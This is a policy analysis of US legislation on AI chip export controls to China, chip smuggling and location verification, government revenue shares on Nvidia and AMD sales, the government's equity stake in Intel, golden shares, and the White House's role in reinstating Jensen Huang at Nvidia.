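Congress had not passed the annual defence bill by 4 December. The House approved its version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). The Senate's version contained the first three bills in the table. Bloomberg reporter Maggie Eastland wrote that Tim Scott, the last senator whose consent was needed, had agreed on 3 December to include them in the final package. Both houses still had to vote on it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the three measures will probably become law.

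The U.S. Senate's ***AI OVERWATCH Act*** (2026), as Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren introduced it in April, sorts chips into two tiers. The Commerce Department would have to refuse every licence for the top tier, which starts at a processing score of 21,000 and includes Blackwell. That tier would also include much weaker data-centre chips first marketed after 1 January 2026, so Nvidia could not design a new chip just below the main limit, as it did after 2022. According to Eastland, the version in the defence package bars Blackwell-class sales for at least 18 months.

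The lower tier includes the H200. The department would have to send Congress each proposed licence at least 30 days before approving it, and certify that the sale would not help China's military, reduce the supply to American buyers or erode the American lead in total computing power. The April text would also cancel existing licences and block new ones until the government gave Congress a strategy for AI competition with China. The House version began as an attempt to copy Congress's reviews of arms sales, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025). It would mainly make it harder for a president to relax controls as part of a trade deal.

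The Chip Security Act deals with chips that a company exports legally and someone later moves to China. The Congressional Budget Office (2026) lists on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as checks the Commerce Department could choose from. An inspector can count the chips in a building but can't visit every building often. An attestation is a signed statement that the chips are where they should be. It is cheap, and prosecutors can use a false one against the company that signed it, but it will not stop a company that expects to get away with lying.

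Signals can be used to check a chip's location more often. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets the reply within 5 milliseconds, the signal can have travelled at most 1,500 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 750 kilometres and can't be in China. A slow reply proves much less, because ordinary network congestion also causes delays. The method would fail if a smuggler copied the key and answered from Singapore. It also can't detect a Chinese customer who rents the chip remotely.

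Nvidia and other companies had said that tracking was untested and might be infeasible. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software, which can locate processors for government audits. That makes the technical objection much weaker, though nobody yet knows how well the software would resist a determined smuggler. CBO expects the bureau to need only ten more staff to carry out the bill, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. If location checks work, they would also be milder than licensing every shipment to Malaysia, because honest buyers could prove where their chips were.

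**The Match Act** targets chipmaking machines. American officials would negotiate with the Netherlands, Japan and other allies, and would impose American controls on foreign toolmakers if the talks failed. The United States already claims jurisdiction over some foreign products made with American technology. An earlier version of the bill would have banned companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but Congress has softened it to allow servicing with American permission. Servicing matters because Chinese factories already own many of ASML's older machines. The bill would be costly for the Netherlands, where ASML is based, because the company expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue this year.

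The Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department clear authority over rented computing, which would remove most of the doubt about the November rule. According to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, the AI Overwatch Act now contains provisions on rented computing that the White House helped write. If those provisions survive, the Remote Access Security Act may matter less.

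The GAIN AI Act was the only one of the five that was mainly about securing chips. It would have required chipmakers to serve American customers before exporting to China, so it would have denied China chips only during a shortage. Nvidia lobbied against it with the White House's support, and negotiators dropped it from the 2025 defence bill. The Office of Senator Jim Banks points out that the January rule on the H200 then adopted the Act's central idea.

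### Computing power and the small gap between models

The argument for denying chips to China has three premises: computing power limits what Chinese AI companies can do, China can't replace the chips soon, and the controls keep the chips out. If any of these were false, denial would achieve little.

The most common objection to the first premise is that Chinese models are nearly as good as American ones despite four years of controls. In AISI's tests of hacking ability, the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, trailed closed ones by only four to seven months. If companies with far fewer chips can get that close, chips may matter less than American officials think.

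But Chinese companies may have had more of the best chips than the law was meant to allow. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, concluded in November that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Minimax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Blackwell chips, according to Singh. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* describes a study that found numerical patterns in the published weights of Chinese models suggesting the same. If these findings are right, the small gap is evidence that chips got past the controls, and little can be inferred from it about how Chinese labs would do without American chips. The labs can also catch up partly through distillation, which chip controls don't prevent.

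Computing power also determines how many copies of a model a company can run. Two countries might have equally good models, but one could run ten times as many copies for research or hacking. Comparing their best models would not show this difference. When the November rule appeared, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said it "sets everyone back in China". Lau had reason to complain about any restriction, but he would have had less reason if Tencent had plenty of good alternatives. The premise is probably true, though chips seem to limit the scale of Chinese AI more than the quality of its best models.

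### Whether China can replace the chips

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, by the research group Epoch AI (2026), compares one of China's largest AI data centres with the largest in the world. It estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee. China has abundant electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and even its best chips do less computation with the same power.

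Comparing two sites can't establish the gap between two countries, because China could spread its chips over many smaller data centres. The comparison is better evidence about very large training runs, which are easier to carry out in one place. Epoch's explanation, that Huawei can't make enough good chips, does apply to the whole country.

DeepSeek's experience is the best evidence on the other side. The company said in December that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handled substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). This shows that Huawei's chips can answer users' questions at scale. Training a frontier model is harder, since the chips have to exchange results constantly without failing. But the two kinds of work aren't entirely separate, because answering questions on Huawei chips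 frees Nvidia chips for training.

Supporters of selling advanced chips to China have cited Huawei's progress as a reason to allow the sales. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has long said that shutting American companies out of China helps their Chinese competitors. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said in January that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". On this view, Chinese developers who write software for Nvidia's chips will keep needing them, and Huawei will lose customers whose purchases would have funded its research.

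That argument works only if Beijing lets the chips in. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University said that China had largely refused to accept H200s even before Nvidia stopped shipping them. If Beijing turned away better chips to protect its own industry, it is unlikely to abandon that industry because Washington offers a few more. The refusal could also mean that Chinese officials think they can manage with Huawei's chips, which would count against the second premise. Or they may accept slower progress now in return for independence later. The April text of the AI Overwatch Act would require the Commerce Department to study whether access to American chips would lead China to reduce its own production.

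The evidence suggests that China can't fully replace American chips in the next year or two. The evidence is weaker for later years, and the controls themselves give Chinese companies a stronger reason to buy from Huawei. The Match Act therefore matters to the other bills, because if China could buy and maintain all the chipmaking machines it needed, denying it finished chips would only delay it.

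### Smuggling and enforcement

The best-known suspected case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that runs data centres in Malaysia. It bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). American officials suspect it of helping to divert chips to China, which it denies. The Business Times' *US to curb Chinese access to AI chips* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said four agencies had wanted to put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist, but the Commerce Department, which had the final say, had not. The Treasury and the National Security Council then wrote the November rule themselves.

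This evidence makes it easy to confuse smuggling with renting, because patterns in a model's weights can suggest what kind of chip trained it but not where the chip was. Moving a Blackwell chip to China without a licence was illegal throughout, but renting one in Malaysia was, in many cases, lawful or at least legally unsettled until November. So even if the findings about Blackwell are correct, some of the training may have broken no rule. Customs officers could do nothing about training on chips rented abroad, though the November rule might restrict it.

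Imperfect enforcement can still be useful. If rented chips abroad provide a quarter of China's computing power and the new rule removed all of them, Chinese companies would have to expand the rest by a third to make up the loss. If the share had first grown to a third, they would have to expand the rest by half. In practice the rule won't remove all of these chips, because data centres can keep each group of Chinese customers below the computing power of 750 H200s, and a customer can hide its identity by renting through a company registered elsewhere. Chinese AI companies were also trying to reserve capacity abroad before the rule arrived.

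The controls had leaked badly before November, so the third premise is the weakest of the three. That is a reason to fix enforcement before adding more bans. Location checks and rules on renting would address the ways Chinese companies have been getting access, whereas a stricter ban would do little to stop a reseller in Singapore. These measures also risk retaliation. China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures against the November rule, and these could include new limits on minerals.

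### The government's share of sales to China

In August 2025 Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from selling H20 chips in China, and AMD accepted the same terms for a similar chip. The government then issued the licences it had been withholding.

The payment weakens the security argument because it did not change what a Chinese military laboratory could do with an H20. If the sale was too dangerous in July, it was still too dangerous in August, and if it was safe, officials had no security reason to delay it or charge for it. The arrangement also gave the government a reason to approve more sales, and signalled to other companies that they might be able to pay to avoid a control. Its legality was doubtful because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export control law forbids fees for considering a licence application.

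Defenders replied that the H20 was not the chip to worry about. Trump called it obsolete, and Bessent said the government would not sell China the advanced chips. In their view, officials had already decided the sale was acceptable, so taxpayers might as well share in a profit that depended on the government's permission. Nvidia had also agreed to the terms, so defenders could say the payment was not a tax.

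A better defence of the 15%, that it charges for the harm each sale does to others as a pollution tax does, still has three weaknesses. Such a charge should reflect the size of the harm, but officials published no estimate of it. It should also be higher for riskier buyers, but Nvidia paid the same rate for all of them. And a charge works best when money can repair the damage, but money can't easily repair the damage from helping a rival's armed forces.

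The H200 arrangement has a similar weakness. Nvidia had to bring the chips into the United States before sending them to China, so that the government could collect the 25% import tariff without explicitly taxing exports. The chips had to enter the country for testing anyway. The tests, the quantity limit and the buyer checks all have some connection to security or American supply, but the tariff raises money whether or not the buyer is dangerous.

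## Government as shareholder and its say over who runs a company

The US government's cut of Nvidia's sales to China gave it revenue but no say in how Nvidia ran its business. It has gone further with other companies and taken shares. *Trump says he talked Nvidia’s board into reinstating Jensen Huang* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cites a Council on Foreign Relations count of 49 investments in companies since January 2025, worth $30.8 billion in total.

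A shareholder's influence depends on the rights attached to its shares, and a president can also pressure a company in which the government owns no stake.

| Form | What the government can do | Security purpose it could serve | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive stake | Collect its share of any gains | Keep a vital supplier in business when private investors won't | No power over how the company spends the money |
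| Voting stake | Help choose directors and vote on mergers | Stop a sale to a hostile buyer, or replace directors who neglect security | Other shareholders may outvote it |
| Golden share | Veto decisions on an agreed list | Keep a factory or headquarters in the country | Can't make the company build anything |
| Informal pressure | Ask the board for almost anything | Warn directors quickly about a danger that officials can't discuss in public | No published standard, and usually nothing to challenge in court |

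A passive stake does the least for security, because a grant or loan would supply the same money and could come with conditions. Its advantage is that taxpayers share the profit if the company recovers.

### What the government got from Intel

Intel is the only American company that both develops and manufactures leading-edge processors in the United States, which is the national security argument for supporting it. By August 2025 it had received $2.2 billion in CHIPS Act grants, and the Commerce Department had promised further payments as its factories reached agreed milestones.

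On 7 August 2025 Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his ties to China. The two met at the White House four days later, and Trump began praising Tan. *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) quotes Intel's notes of a call soon afterwards, in which David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, told the company not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". Shapiro accepted that the board could refuse, but said he could not predict the consequences. The directors thought the terms unattractive but approved them two days later. Intel's lawyers say the board did negotiate and won the immediate release of the grants.

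According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), the government agreed to pay $8.9 billion for up to 433.3 million shares, or 9.9% of the company. It had already awarded Intel all of that money as grants. Intel received $5.7 billion when the deal closed. The other $3.2 billion is for Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for defence and intelligence agencies. Intel releases the shares for that portion only as it receives the payments.

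The Commerce Department has no seat on Intel's board and no special right to information. It must vote for the board's nominees and proposals, except where a vote would threaten the deal or Intel's relationship with the government. The directors can therefore count on nearly a tenth of the votes. Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder, is suing to cancel the deal. He objects that the board could have issued non-voting shares but took the votes for itself (Paisner, 2026, *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint*).

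The term with the clearest security purpose is a five-year warrant, an option to buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each. The government can use it only if Intel stops owning at least 51% of its foundry business. At the 1 December 2026 share price of $62.54, the government would gain about $10 billion at the other shareholders' expense, which gives Intel a strong reason to keep the factories. But the same penalty would apply if Intel sold the factories to a better-run American company, and the warrant doesn't oblige Intel to expand them.

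The deal's legal basis is uncertain. The Commerce Department relies on wording in the CHIPS Act that lets it enter into such transactions "as may be necessary", according to the Los Angeles Times' *How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel to give* (2026). Paisner replies that nothing in the Act contemplates the government owning shares. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump Administration's Dealing in Companies Is on Shaky Ground*, a former Pentagon industrial policy chief notes that Congress has expressly let a handful of agencies buy equity. That favours Paisner, because it suggests that Congress gives explicit permission when it wants an agency to own shares. Intel warned investors that a court or Congress might find the deal void. A federal judge is due to hear Paisner's case on 10 December.

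The stake has done very well as an investment. The Los Angeles Times valued it at $27.1 billion on 1 December, down from $61.7 billion at its peak on 30 June. Both figures include shares that Intel has reserved for the government but not yet released. Kasanmascheff (2026), in *How Trump Used Chip Funding to Secure a U.S. Stake in Intel*, reports that Intel released about 24 million of the 159 million reserved shares in the nine months to 26 September. If there were no other releases, the government owned about 299 million shares outright, worth $18.7 billion.

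Intel's share price is a poor measure of whether the deal made the country safer. *Intel-Aktie verliert ein Drittel an Wert* (2026) describes how it fell by about 30% in late October after a disappointing sales forecast, but that fall would not have made Intel's American factories any less useful in a blockade of Taiwan.

The stake probably didn't add any chip capacity. The original grants paid Intel for reaching milestones. In return for shares, the Commerce Department dropped those milestones and its claim to part of each project's cash flow above a set level, according to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) for the closing. It kept the bans on spending the money abroad or on share buybacks. The government thus gave up some control over construction in exchange for a financial asset. Senator Elizabeth Warren complained in a September 2025 letter to Lutnick that Trump had handed Intel billions "with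 no meaningful strings attached" (Senate Banking Committee, 2025).

Supporters could reply that milestones are useless if a company runs out of money before reaching them. Intel did recover, and the early cash may have helped. A year later it sold $23 billion of new shares to investors at $95 each, according to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2026) and Intel (2026). It expected to spend about $20 billion on plants and equipment in 2026 and considerably more in 2027.

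But demand for server processors explains the expansion at least as well. *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the foundry business still lost $1.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and that its programmes for outside customers were unfinished. *Das Datacenter-Geschäft als Retter* (Hardwareluxx, 2026) notes that much of the foundry's work was still for Intel itself. These results contain no evidence of a factory that the original grants would not have helped pay for.

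The government also has more influence over Intel than its voting rights suggest. Semafor's *Lip-Bu Tan sought US blessing for Intel's stock sale* (2026) reports that Tan called Lutnick before announcing the August share sale, and that Lutnick approved of the idea. A chief executive would naturally consult the largest shareholder, but Lutnick also decides on tariff relief and export licences, so Tan would have had good reason to call him even if the government had owned no Intel shares.

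### Golden shares in the United States and China

In January 2025 President Biden blocked Japan's Nippon Steel from buying U.S. Steel, citing national security. Trump allowed the purchase in June in return for a golden share. U.S. Steel now needs the president's consent to move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, transfer production or jobs abroad, or close certain plants. The share pays no dividend, so the government has control but no claim on the profits, roughly the reverse of the Intel deal.

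The golden share does better than the Intel stake on the fourth condition, because the alternative was to ban the purchase. It does worse on the first, because Japan is an ally and an American steelworks stays in America whoever owns it. The veto could still matter if a future owner wanted to close plants that the country would need in a war.

The first known use of the golden share in U.S. Steel had more to do with jobs than with wartime supply. In September 2025 the company planned to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, while continuing to pay the workers. It dropped the plan after Lutnick reportedly threatened to use the share's veto. A government can justify a golden share as protection against a wartime shortage and then use it to block an unpopular business decision.

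China's version is usually called a special management share. A state-backed fund buys about 1% of a technology company's Chinese subsidiary and receives far more rights than a stake that size would normally carry. In 2021 one such fund bought 1% of ByteDance's main domestic subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. Officials have also taken small stakes in subsidiaries of Weibo and Alibaba. The shares help the government supervise what these companies publish on their social networks and video services.

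U.S. Steel's golden share covers factories, jobs and the company's location, while a government-appointed director at a Chinese media company can influence what people read. A golden share in an AI developer could resemble either. If it covered only a sale to a foreign buyer or sending model weights abroad, it would serve a definite security purpose, though the government can already block foreign takeovers and control technology exports. If it covered how models were trained, officials could use it to change the models' answers on politics.

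### Public stakes in AI developers

Most proposals for public stakes in AI companies are about sharing wealth. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, cites a Financial Times report that Sam Altman suggested each leading AI company give 5% of its equity to US sovereign funds. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a 50% levy that the companies would pay in stock. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, recommends a small stake, held in a fund that the departments regulating or buying AI could not access. Before it went public, Anthropic announced a fund of its own, subject to shareholder approval.

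| Proposal | Who would benefit | Government's say over the company |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 5% | The public, through a sovereign fund | Little, even if the shares carried votes |
| Sanders's 50% levy | The public, through the government | Possibly control, if the shares carried votes |
| Kalash's ring-fenced fund | The public, through computing, retraining or dividends | None, by design |
| Anthropic's public benefit fund | Charities or groups of people | None |

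Anthropic would put 5% of its shares into the fund. Its board could add another 2% each time the company's value rose by 50% above a baseline, according to The National. Anthropic has set aside $200 million to study AI's effects on the labour market, one of the fund's areas of focus.

None of these plans would make it harder for a foreign intelligence service to steal a model. Only Sanders's levy might give the government enough votes to order better security, and a licensing law could require the same of every lab without transferring any shares. The plans should therefore be judged on whether they share the gains from AI fairly.

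They could still affect security indirectly. Kalash thinks a small public stake could be cheap "political insurance" for companies that fear stricter regulation or a break-up, and warns that it must not buy them leniency. Kalash's proposed safeguards include suspended or capped votes, no exemption from competition or liability law, no preference in government contracts, and no automatic rescue if the company fails. Altman's suggestion could be sincere and still serve OpenAI in this way. Anthropic's fund carries less of this risk because the government would own nothing, but the company would keep more control over who benefits.

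### The reinstatement of Jensen Huang

The US government pressed for a change of leadership at Intel before it became a shareholder. On August 7, 2025, President Trump called for chief executive Lip-Bu Tan to resign over his ties to Chinese companies. Trump praised Tan after the two met on August 11, and Tan kept his job. On August 22, Intel announced that the government would take a stake of about 10 percent. The agreement gave the government no board seat and required it to vote with Intel's board on most matters.

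The concern was legitimate because a foreign intelligence service with access to Nvidia's chief executive might learn about unreleased chips or influence how strictly the company followed export controls. Curi, Caputo and Isenstadt (2026), in *Too big to fail*, report that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had circulated a memo on the intelligence to senior officials earlier in the year, when Nvidia was lobbying to sell more chips to China. A senior official told them that the intelligence never established that Huang was compromised or had knowingly broken the law.

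Nvidia's chair at first said the board "does not intend" to bring Huang back (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*). On Sunday 22 November Trump publicly called for Huang's return, and that night he phoned into a board meeting to argue for it. Vice President JD Vance and other officials also lobbied the company. On Monday the directors voted unanimously to reinstate Huang. In a statement that Mint published in full, Nvidia said "input from senior levels of the United States government" had made the board confident that his return posed no national security risk. The statement did not name the officials or describe their evidence.

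People on both sides appealed to national security. The intelligence about Huang was the reason to keep him out, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had called for a chief executive from outside the company. But a source close to Vance told Curi and colleagues that officials saw keeping Huang as the best option for national security. Trump said Huang's return would be best for the company and the country.

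The sources who spoke to Curi and colleagues mostly gave economic reasons. Nvidia's shares had slumped, and Huang's allies told Trump that Huang was "too big to fail". A falling share price hurts investors, but it is not an attack or coercion. Huang's supporters could argue more plausibly that American AI depends on Nvidia's chips and that the company would be weaker without its co-founder. But the directors already had good reason to consider his value to Nvidia, and they initially decided to do without him, so it is hard to see what private failure the president was correcting.

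The government had access to secret intelligence that the directors lacked. If officials thought Huang was innocent, telling the board so was fair to him and useful to the company. It would have been better for an intelligence agency to give the independent directors investigating the matter a written assessment, without recommending whom to appoint. Instead, the reassurance came while the president was campaigning for one result. Trump also holds Nvidia shares worth tens of millions of dollars, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. The White House says outside firms manage his investments independently and denies any conflict of interest.

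Most worryingly, Osmonbekov reports that Trump described to the Wall Street Journal a promise he had made to Nvidia's directors: if they brought Huang back, the government would not penalise Nvidia over any breaches of securities law or export rules that might come to light. The Securities and Exchange Commission was already investigating the company. Supporters defended the intervention on security grounds, but if officials kept such a promise, it would weaken the controls meant to keep advanced chips out of China. Trump did say publicly that Nvidia should continue its own investigation of its export compliance, but an internal investigation is a poor substitute for the threat of a penalty.

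Some of the Nvidia board's actions would make sense no matter who ran the company. The board created a committee of independent directors to oversee export controls and national security risks, began looking for a chief compliance officer, and kept open its investigation of the intelligence effort against Huang. In Congress, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked which officials had given the assurances, and three House committees scheduled interviews with Huang and Nvidia's general counsel for early December.

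The pressure on Nvidia's board resembles the campaign against Tan at Intel, although Trump wanted Huang reinstated and Tan removed. In both cases he cited the national interest, published no evidence, and relied on powers unrelated to owning shares. If officials had been willing to act only through a modest voting stake, the government would at least have been limited to a recorded vote in proportion to its holding. Trump told CNBC on the day of Huang's return that he would have "loved" to take a stake in Nvidia, but worried about accusations of insider trading.

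### When the referee owns a team

Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute told CBS News that the government is supposed to be a neutral referee between companies, and that owning shares gives it a stake in them. For example, the Commerce Department holds the government's Intel shares and also helps decide whether Intel's competitors TSMC and Samsung get tariff relief. Even if it treated all three companies fairly, it could struggle to convince TSMC and Samsung that it had.

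Ownership can also make safety rules more expensive for the state. Suppose the government owns 5% of an AI company worth $1 trillion, and a new testing rule would lower the company's value by 10%. The government's stake would lose $5 billion in value, or $50 billion if it owned half the company. The rule would still be worth adopting if it prevented greater harm, but officials would have a new reason to delay it.

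The government's stake in Intel gives officials a reason to favour it over its competitors. The government already has a financial interest in every profitable company through the 21% tax on corporate profits, which makes a 5% stake look less alarming, but the tax applies to competitors too and so gives officials little reason to favour one company over another. If every leading AI company gave up 5%, as Altman reportedly suggested, the government would have no favourite among them, but it would still gain from protecting them all from a new competitor.

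Governments have managed shareholdings before. During the 2008 financial crisis, the United States bought shares in hundreds of banks under a law Congress had passed for the purpose. A former Pentagon official writing for the Council on Foreign Relations thinks public stakes can serve security where private investors leave a gap. The official gives the example of rare earth magnets, which the United States led the world in producing in the 1990s and now has to buy from China. The official also thinks Congress should define when the government may take a stake and should outlaw conflicts of interest.

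Kalash's ring-fenced fund would deal with part of the conflict, because the people managing the shares would not write the rules. It would offer less protection against a president who can dismiss both the fund's managers and the regulators, or who calls the board directly. And officials who could not vote the shares could do little with them to improve security. Separating the two roles would therefore make public ownership safer but weaken the security case for it.

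Government ownership could also hurt a company's sales abroad. Sales outside the United States made up 76% of Intel's revenue in 2024, and Intel warned investors that government ownership could subject it to other countries' laws on foreign subsidies. Foreign buyers might also fear that an American official could ask a part-owned company for their data or cut off their supply. American politicians cited the Chinese state's 1% share in ByteDance's subsidiary as a reason to distrust TikTok, so they would have little basis to object if other governments distrusted Intel for the same reason.

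There is little sign so far that foreign customers are leaving Intel. Its total revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 21% higher than a year earlier, though a shortage of server processors may have left buyers with few alternatives. A government can also cut off a company's foreign customers without owning any of its shares, as happened to Anthropic's users abroad in June. Foreign buyers have more reason to worry about officials' powers under American law than about the government's 9.9% stake in Intel.
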